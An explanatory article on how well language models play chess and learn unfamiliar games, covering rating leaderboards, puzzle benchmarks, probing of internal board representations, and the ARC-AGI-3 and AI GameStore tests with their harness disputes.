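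Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two ratings on Kaggle's chess leaderboard by February 2026. Google has an interest in the result because it runs the arena and builds both models, but it has published the harness for others to inspect.

A later study by Liu and colleagues, presented at a conference in July 2026, is more pessimistic. None of its 13 models beat Maia-1100, a neural network trained to play like a human amateur, and some lost to random play. However, the "1100" is the rating of the players Maia-1100 imitates. Its own rating for slow games on the chess site Lichess is about 1628, so a model could lose to it and still be a decent club player. The result was also out of date for the best models by the time it was published. On 5 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, checkmated the stronger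 Maia-1900 at least six times without making an illegal move.

### Ratings in November 2026

Those six games come from an independent leaderboard on the Lichess scale. Four programs with fixed ratings anchor its scale: a random mover at 400, Maia-1100 at 1628, Maia-1900 at 1816 and the engine Eubos at 2357. The models play these programs and each other. On 15 November 2026 its leading entries included:

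| Model (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |

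Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released that month, won seven of its 13 games, lost five and drew one. It leads GPT-6 Astra by 247 points, plus or minus about 229. That is barely enough to call Carbon stronger, especially since the model at the top of a long table is more likely to have been lucky so far. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is nine months older, could easily be due to chance. Carbon has a lower rating at its high setting, 2101, but that rating comes from one lost game and is no evidence that extra thinking hurts it.

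For some older models, the rating depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium setting, from 34 games, and 1963 at its high setting, from 51 games, so any claim about how well it plays chess needs to specify the setting. GPT-5.5's rating varies much less, staying between 378 and 523 at every setting from low to extra-high. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without a reasoning phase, is still rated 1643, higher than many of its successors.

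The top models' ratings may be too high. Eubos had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, for 63½ points. A player rated 2357 should score only about 57 in 64 games against opponents whose true strength is 2000. The leaderboard's maintainer added Eubos to measure the top models better, so if they were most of its opponents, their ratings should probably be lower. The maintainer also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better than programs at finding and exploiting an opponent's habitual mistakes. With those reservations, the best models now appear to play at the level of a strong club player, far below the best engines and equally far above the models that couldn't beat a random mover in 2025.

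Illegal moves have become rare but haven't disappeared. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being legal and errors are independent, the chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Multiplying by 0.995 again, as the "coherence" score in *ChessBench* does, gives 0.81, which is also the leaderboard's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 99.5% and the leaderboard's 0.81 come from different harnesses, so the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a high legality rate per move and a much lower coherence score can describe the same behavior.

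### One model with several ratings

Gemini 3.1 Pro has taken more of these tests than most models, and its ratings are hard to reconcile. The Lichess-scaled leaderboard rates it 2037 or 2178, depending on the setting. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that collects results from many leaderboards, reports ratings of 1511 on LLM Chess in April and 1874 on a fourth board, the AI Chess Leaderboard. *ChessBench* gives 1149. The 1511 and 1149 ratings are second-hand.

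Part of the disagreement comes from where each scale starts. LLM Chess uses chess.com ratings and measured the random mover at −122, while the Lichess-scaled leaderboard puts its random mover at 400. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore 1,633 points above random play on LLM Chess and 1,637 above it on the other board at the medium setting. The match is probably this close partly by chance, since 400 is the lowest rating Lichess allows and nobody measured it. Still, it supports the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*'s warning against comparing ratings from different pools of players.

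*ChessBench* rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and GPT-5.5 at 1119, a gap of 30 points. On the Lichess-scaled leaderboard, GPT-5.5's best rating is 523, more than 1,500 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moving a scale's zero point doesn't change the gaps between ratings, so something else must differ between the tests, such as the opponents, the harness or the reasoning settings. *ChessBench* doesn't say which settings the models used. It also calls 1149 the strength of a novice or casual player, which treats the rating as if it were on FIDE's scale, though it acknowledges that the two scales may not be interchangeable. The safest use of the *ChessBench* ratings is to compare models within that table.

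### Epoch AI's puzzles

A test that counts correct answers avoids the problem of rating pools. Epoch AI generated its 100 puzzles itself so that they could not appear in any model's training data. A program first played six random moves for each side, and Stockfish then finished the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish then searched the game at full strength for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where the answer was an obvious capture, such as taking an undefended piece. A model receives the position in FEN, without a list of legal moves, and gets credit only for the best move.

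This procedure selects moves that are easy to miss, and the human results confirm that the puzzles are hard. Of Epoch's five human players, those rated 2400 and 2035 each solved 75%. One rated 2265 solved 50%, one rated 1700 solved 47% (excluding a puzzle whose solution the player had accidentally seen), and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. The players whose times Epoch recorded averaged between two and seven minutes per puzzle. Each player had only 20 puzzles, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and the order of the five players means little. All five were experienced players, so their scores are also a poor guide to how people in general would do.

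When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Version 2, in October 2026, also graded answers by exact match instead of having a language model judge them, and Epoch reran every model it could. By 23 November the best score was 79%, according to Epoch AI's comparison page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. This is above the best human score, but the five players received harder puzzles than average, on which models scored 5.4 points lower than on the full set. Allowing for that, the leading model and the two best players are about level. On this kind of test, language models can now find good chess moves as well as a strong club player.

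Doing well on the puzzles doesn't guarantee good games, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51% of them, while an OpenAI model released on 11 December 2025 solved 60%. The only OpenAI models from that month on the Lichess-scaled leaderboard are versions of GPT-5.2, and the best of them is rated 1072, about 1,100 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting.

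## Finding out why a model plays chess badly

A lost game does not show why the model lost. A model that puts its queen where a pawn can take it may have lost track of the pawn, or it may have known the position but failed to consider the reply. It may have seen too little chess in training to track the board or consider replies well. Or it may play much better when given the same game in a different format. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one thing and holding the rest constant.

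| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the board | Supply the current position or the legal moves | Far fewer illegal moves and blunders |
| Failing to look ahead | Allow more reasoning, or have software search through replies | Better moves from the same information |
| Too little chess in training | Train the model on many more games | Better play in positions it has never met |
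| A format that hides what the model knows | Present the same game in another layout | Better play with the same weights |

### A queen for a pawn

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chess puzzles and published its reasoning in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* In one position, White has a king on g1, a queen on e5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h4. Black has a king on g8, rooks on b7 and d4, and pawns on d5, e6, f7, g6 and h5. It is White's move, and the prompt gives the position in FEN and lists every legal move.

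White's queen can take the undefended rook on d4. If Black's other rook then gives check on b1, White's king can move safely to h2. The model instead took the pawn on d5 with the queen, which either the e6 pawn or the d4 rook can then capture.

Its written reasoning misdescribes the board. It mentions "two queens and the rook on the first rank", but White has one queen and no rook, and only the king is on that rank. It calls the queen's move to c7 a check, although the list marks checks with a plus sign and that move has none. It then dismisses the winning capture as one of fifteen "more defensive moves".

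The model's reasoning also contains no black moves, although the prompt had an instruction to consider the opponent's likely response to each candidate move. Looking one move ahead would have ruled out the capture on d5, but only if the model had the pieces on the right squares. Because the model both misplaced pieces and failed to look ahead, the log isn't enough to determine which failure led to the loss of the queen. A model's written reasons may also differ from the computation that produced its move.

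### Reading the board

Some models in *LLM CHESS* misread the board even though they can request it on every turn. According to one of the benchmark's error messages, a model playing Black tried to move White's knight to a square that a knight couldn't have reached. In another, a model tried to capture diagonally with a black pawn on an empty square. Some models requested the list of legal moves and then chose a move that wasn't on it.

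Putting the board into every prompt, so the model didn't have to ask for it, raised Grok 3 Mini's score against the random mover by 5 points and o4-mini's by 10, though both gains could be due to chance. Putting the legal moves into every prompt raised the scores by 7 and 20 points, respectively. A list of legal moves gives the model information about the board and also spares it from applying the rules. The models' results without the list and with FEN suggest that Grok 3 Mini needed that help, while o4-mini had more trouble with the board drawn in chess symbols than with the rules.

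Both models blundered less often when the prompt included the game's earlier moves. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% of moves to 3.5%, and o4-mini's fell by more. A player who reads the board perfectly gains little from seeing the earlier moves, so either they helped the models work out where the pieces stood, or they made the prompt look more like the game records in the training data.

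Researchers can test board tracking more directly by looking inside a network. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, usually much smaller model that researchers train to predict something from those activations after the main network's training has ended. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains the method with Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The probe is trained on many pairs of a layer's activations after a move and the actual board at that point, and it learns to predict the board from the activations. A small nonlinear probe gets only about 2% of the squares wrong.

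This shows that the network's activations contain the board, but the network might not use that information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, tested this by altering the activations until the probe decoded a board that differed on one square, then checking whether the network's predicted legal moves fitted the altered board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), edits like this led the network to predict moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

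The 2023 paper also found that Othello-GPT encodes each piece as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained to detect this distinction reads the board well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent the board, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong encoding.

Chess networks turned out to be similar. Karvonen, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), trained probes to recognize 13 possible states of a square: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, and empty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports an F₁ score of 0.99 for a linear probe on a chess network. Missed pieces and false alarms both lower F₁, and a perfect score is 1. Many squares are empty or unchanged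 from the start of the game and so could be easy to guess, but excluding them lowers the score only to 0.98. Probes can recover very little of the board from the first layer's output, so later layers must compute it from the moves.

These small networks, trained on one game, show that learning to predict the next move can produce an accurate internal representation of the board. A chatbot trained mostly on other text may have a poor one or none.

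### The GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct anomaly

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues a piece of text instead of replying to messages as a chat model does. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it the moves so far in PGN, the standard format for game records, under a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model predicted the next move. It played at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal.

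Many later chat models still rank below it on the Lichess-scaled leaderboard. Four chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo lost all their games in *LLM CHESS* because they kept giving replies the software couldn't accept.

In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight ran 13 language models against Stockfish at its weakest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) described the results as largely what one would expect, with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the one surprise. Dynomight considered four explanations, which a forum post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, summarizes:

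- Large models learn chess, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- This model trained on more chess games.
- Its architecture differs in some way that matters.
- Different types of training data compete with each other.

Carlini's experiments make it unlikely that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, as one reader suspected. He took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to find a different legal sequence of moves, usually an absurd one, that led to the same position. The model did only about half as well on the puzzles with the substitute history. A hidden engine should have done about equally well with both, because it needs only the position. When White played a joke opening, bringing the king out on the second move, the model also brought out its own king, which is a terrible move but a good prediction of what people do in joke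 games.

Carlini gives two possible reasons for the drop on puzzles. The model may have taken the strange moves as a sign of weak players and imitated them, or the moves may have disrupted its internal representation of the board. Reading that representation from the model's activations could help decide between these, but doing so requires the model's weights, which OpenAI hasn't released.

Dynomight's later experiments support the idea that format matters. According to Willison (2024), GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct when Dynomight included three examples of correct input and output in the prompt and had the model repeat the whole game before giving its move. Chat training had evidently not destroyed GPT-4o's ability to play. However, repeating the game both restores the format of a game record and helps the model track the board, so either effect could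 explain the improvement.

*fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a project report from a research training program, tested more prompt formats on the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among prompts that nearly always produced a properly written move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst more than 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as white and 0.25% as black. If errors were independent, the chat model with its best prompt would have about a 13% chance of playing 40 legal moves in a row, compared with about 90% for Instruct as black. The researchers couldn't confidently distinguish the quality of the two models' legal moves when the chat model used its best prompts.

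They then fine-tuned the chat model, training it further on a small set of good moves. This removed most of the differences between prompts that gave the whole game in one block. Prompts that gave the game one message at a time still did worse, and no version became as reliable as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Commenters objected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may change the model too little to settle the question. In a comment, Dynomight interpreted a Twitter post as saying that 100 examples were enough to close the gap. That conflicts with the experiment, which is much stronger evidence than the post.

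The training data probably explains part of what the format experiments leave unexplained. Willison quotes an OpenAI paper stating that GPT-4's training included game records in PGN, all from players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this is why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. But the quotation is about GPT-4 and doesn't include how many games GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct trained on. The format experiments explain much of why chat models looked so weak, but it remains unclear why GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is so good.

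### Looking ahead

Chess engines traditionally search by trying a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to play chess without explicit search. It had 270 million weights and learned from 15 billion position-move pairs that the engine Stockfish had evaluated. Given a position and a move, it estimates the chance of winning after that move. A program can then play by choosing the legal move with the highest estimate.

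Hwang and colleagues report that the network has a rating of 2299, without saying for which pool of players, and that it solves 95.4% of a set of Lichess puzzles. The network learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations of the training moves, which Stockfish had produced by searching. The network may also do some looking ahead within its 16 layers. Even so, the result shows that a model can play well without working through variations step by step, so the lack of a search procedure is not enough to explain bad play.

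Step-by-step reasoning helps general language models play chess. In *LLM CHESS*, o4-mini used about 680 tokens per move at its low reasoning setting and 2,156 at its medium setting. Its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, and the share of moves that matched the engine's best move rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The model could have used the extra tokens to check its opponent's possible replies or to work out where the pieces stood, so this experiment does not show whether looking ahead caused the improvement.

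Software can also search on a model's behalf, asking it for candidate moves and exploring their consequences. *LLM CHESS* tested a simpler method, in which several copies of o4-mini each gave an answer and another copy combined them. Three copies did slightly better than one at the medium setting, and five did slightly worse than three. No step systematically explored the opponent's replies, so these results provide little evidence about how well a language model would play with real search.

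The same technique exposed a problem outside the four causes. DeepSeek R1 scored 32.3% against the random mover on its own, but 62.9% when a model better at following instructions combined R1's answers with those of a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 41.9% to 78.9%. Every game now reached a natural end, so much of the apparent bad chess was a failure to reply in the required format.

### Teaching chess with rewards

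Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that the model is more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. Hwang and colleagues used it to train three models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, on 19,200 puzzle positions. For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and the training software compared their rewards. In one version, a move earned 1 if it was the best move and 0 otherwise. In the other, a move earned its Q(s, a) from the Google DeepMind network, so a move with a 67% chance of winning earned 0.67.

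The graded reward usually worked better, and the all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models. A weak model may get all eight answers wrong, and an all-or-nothing reward then gives the software nothing to compare. But even the models trained with the graded reward stopped improving at 25–30% of the test puzzles, whereas chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%. Training the models first on about 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning made their explanations more thorough but did not raise this limit.

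The researchers suspected that the models knew too little chess to begin with. Before this training, they gave the models a position and one to five legal moves and asked for the resulting position in FEN, and every model scored 0%. The marking probably required the whole string to match, including the move counters, so the score doesn't show how many pieces the models misplaced. On an easier task, choosing the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions got only 52–54% right, barely better than chance. The models also learned nothing useful from reinforcement learning when the prompt didn't list the legal moves.

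This fits the view that rewards mainly strengthen abilities a model already has. However, the training lasted only 150 steps, about 14 hours on four processors, compared with 10 million steps for the Google DeepMind network. Larger models or longer training might have exceeded this limit. The researchers also didn't test their explanation by teaching the same models more chess first.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, fine-tuned a language model on complete games, and it reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish. Hwang and colleagues put the training data at 20 billion tokens and warn that such training can damage a model's ordinary language, reducing its replies to fragments of notation. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but training on large amounts of chess data worked much better than training with rewards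 alone.

### Which causes fit which models

Different models seem to play badly for different reasons. The small models that Hwang and colleagues trained most likely had too little chess in their training to read the board reliably. Much of GPT-4o's trouble came from the format. The reasoning models in *LLM CHESS* improved with more time to think and clearer presentation, and some lost games because they couldn't follow the instructions.

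None of these experiments included the leading models of November 2026. Those models rarely make illegal moves, so serious misreadings of the board must be uncommon. They are more likely to be weak at looking ahead and judging positions, but testing this would require running the same kinds of experiment on them.

Weak play by a chatbot also doesn't show that transformers can't play chess, since the Google DeepMind network is a transformer and plays very well. One of Dynomight's readers objected that chess networks like this choose among labeled moves, as an image classifier chooses among diagnoses, and don't generate text. That is a fair objection to treating them as language models, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct or the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, which both write out their moves as text. A critic could still argue that training on ordinary text will never produce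 a grandmaster, but that is a claim about the training, and one chatbot's bad games can't establish it.

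## Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game

Chess is a poor test of how quickly a language model learns, because nobody outside the company that built the model knows whether it saw a thousand games in training or ten million. Researchers therefore also use games that are new to the model. This limits contamination (test items or close copies of them in the training data) and lets the tester count how many moves the model makes before it learns to play.

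Sample efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A player who masters a puzzle in 40 moves is a hundred times as sample-efficient as one who needs 4,000, even if the two play equally well afterward. Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on sample efficiency.

People need few tries partly because they already know a lot. Someone facing a new puzzle game expects a shape to keep existing, to stop at walls and perhaps to fall, so a single key press can eliminate many possible rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, timed members of the public on games they had never seen. Their successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

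Search programs can win the same kind of game, but they take far more moves. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 player sees

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private. Of the private games, 55 are for a competition and 55, called the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models. The developers of those models could in principle see the games as the models play them.

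The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The games come with no instructions. Models learned from the prompt used at launch that they were playing a game and should win, but not what winning meant.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine rules the player has already learned. A player can restart the current level at any time, but the restart counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

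The designers left out letters, digits, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would not help. They also compared each game with the others. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

In the game s5i5, selecting certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates colored mechanisms. A player has to find these controls, work out which mechanism each one changes, and then use them in the right order. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes the model's notes on what it had worked out by level 8. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for the mechanisms of colors 8 and 10. Another lists the coordinates of the controls.

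### Scoring actions against people

The score for a level compares a, the number of actions the AI system took to finish it, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that takes as many actions as the baseline gets 100%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Testers stop a model when it reaches five times the human median number of actions, where finishing the level would earn 4%. The printed formula allows up to 132% for a level finished in unusually few actions, but the paper's text gives the limit as 115%.

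Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system finishes the first three levels, matching the baseline on levels 1 and 3 but taking twice as many actions on level 2. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%. The total is the average over all games. A system could finish every level and still total 30% if it took a little under twice as many actions as humans, so a total of 30% doesn't mean that the system solved 30% of the games.

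Ten people tried each game, once each, at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the staff never mentioned AI testing to them. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It excludes people who gave up, so it is stricter than the median of everyone tested would be.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each game. For many games, six or more did. An average person would not score 100%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a blog post from The Algorithmic Bridge, claims that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, though its estimate is at least based on data.

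The test counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can compute for any length of time before each move. People could also stop and think, but they had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each one they finished, which gave them a reason to try things. Astra's best run at its high reasoning setting cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A system can therefore learn a game from less experience than a person needs and still cost far more.

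A low action count also doesn't show what the player learned, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues about the ARC-AGI-3 measure. A model and a person may take similar steps without forming the same concepts or revising the same guesses.

### From 0.50% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four models in the April version of the paper. Early coverage in The Decoder, a German AI news site, gave 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players, a tougher standard than the median used later. The easier baseline probably explains much of the rescoring but not all of it, because GPT-5.4's score went down.

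Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Alberto reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July at its high reasoning setting, the only one there was time to test.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, with best scores of 62.7% using ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% using its Provider Adapter harness. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. Once a leading model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected even successful systems to need more exploration than people.

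By November other companies had caught up, and the gap on this test had closed for the strongest systems, though not for language models in general. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2, from 17 November, at 100.00%. The leaderboard includes results from both harnesses, so these figures are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the same one. Smaller models still did badly that autumn. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%, even though both solved more than 60% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

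### What the second harness kept

The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work.

OpenAI had already shown how much these two features matter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record had room for about 42 pictures.

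GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and compaction was on, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unsound because Opus 5's score is an official one, which comes from the private games, and the foundation made those harder.

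OpenAI says the adapter removes an unfair handicap, because a person doesn't forget after each key press why they pressed it, and because OpenAI trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained. Chollet partly agreed. He told critics that settings were fair if they were general-purpose, available to all of a company's customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He objected to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, and he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

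The opposing view is that the adapter gives the model help from outside. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where choosing what to write down is the model's job. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to Astra's results with reasoning turned off:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
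|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Keeping a usable record of the game evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move, though this doesn't settle whether that record counts as help. Preserved private reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since there should have been little to preserve with reasoning off. Compaction probably explains some of it, but the table doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

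Astra's scores also dip oddly in the Standard column, where it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

The handicap reading is more convincing if the question is whether the system can learn an unfamiliar game. Nothing in the adapter describes the games, and what it retains comes from the model's own play. By contrast, researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the researchers' ideas about what a game would require.

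The Standard score is safer for comparing models because every company's model gets the same interface. TNW noted that its own launch coverage was among the reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### How unfamiliar the games were

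Private games keep a model from memorizing solutions, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, on purpose or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's color numbering, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned that numbering.

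Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have rewarded exploration and rule-finding on similar puzzles, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The article cites Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

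Two puzzles are weak evidence, but they point to a limit of the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game but not the practice it had beforehand. People also have prior practice, from years of handling objects and often from playing video games. Nobody has measured the two kinds of preparation on a common scale, so the result is stronger evidence about learning new games of this kind than about learning anything new.

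ARC Prize's statements about AGI are in some tension. Its website says that AGI can be declared when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported Chollet as saying that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress toward AGI. Yet when Astra passed the human baseline, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress and declined to call it AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. That reasoning sets a sensible limit on what 55 games can establish, and the foundation took the same position at launch.

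### AI GameStore

A broader sample of games would help with this problem. In *AI GAMESTORE* (February 2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues proposed testing AI on the whole range of games that people make for one another, and built a system for producing them in quantity. They started with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam, and kept popular, highly rated ones. With help from a language model, they then selected 100 that would work as short games with a score and needed little specialist knowledge.

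Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each game from a description. Automated tests checked for bugs, and a person played the result and asked for changes, over an average of 4.7 rounds. A finished game took about half an hour to make, so testers can replace any that leak into training data. Ying and colleagues released 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

In this test, 106 people recruited online played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models, all from 2025, played every game three times. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test gave models a description of the game. The harness paused the game after every second of play, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for the next second's actions.

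The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the top six were too close to separate statistically. The models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. They scored 10–30% of the median on most of the others and beat it on a few easy ones.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, so, like Fourati's for GPT-5, it depends on the score assigned to failures. Ying and colleagues counted anything below 1% of the human level as 1%. A model at that floor on 35 games and at 20% on the other 65 would average about 7%. With a floor of 0.1%, it would average about 3%, though both averages are far below the human level.

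Three annotators had rated how heavily each game relied on seven abilities. The models did worst on games that needed memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. The ratings can't show what went wrong inside a model, because they describe only the games, and a game that needs planning often needs memory too. Ying and colleagues also considered whether the harness let the models react quickly enough. In a game with fast-moving objects, a player who commits to a full second of actions at a time can do badly, however well that player understands the rules.

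These games were also more familiar to the players than ARC-AGI-3's. They imitate popular titles, and people judged their rules to be very close to those of the originals. Some of the human players had presumably played similar games on their phones, and the models had probably read about them, so the comparison reflects both learning and prior skill for humans and models. The seven models also predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the 8.5% can't be taken to describe the models of late 2026 until someone tests the newest ones.

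### Following rules that are written down

Learning a game takes at least two abilities: discovering its rules and working out what follows from them. A test can isolate the second ability by giving the model the complete rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests models this way on 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man. General game playing is an older research field whose programs receive a game's rules only when play begins. The rules are written in a logical language that describes the starting position, the legal moves and how each move changes the position. Software can compute the exact answer, so the researchers didn't need to judge whether a move was good.

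They asked four models to predict the position after one move, to list every legal move, and to predict the position after a series of moves. In a final task, the models chose the moves themselves and gave the resulting position. Under the strictest measure, an answer is correct only if it contains every fact about the position and nothing else.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, correctly gave the position after one move 95.6% of the time. It listed every legal move without errors 83.9% of the time on average, but only 15% in chess, where a position can have dozens of legal moves. A list that misses one legal move out of 30 fails this test, though the omission might never matter in a game, so the 15% doesn't measure how often the model plays illegal moves.

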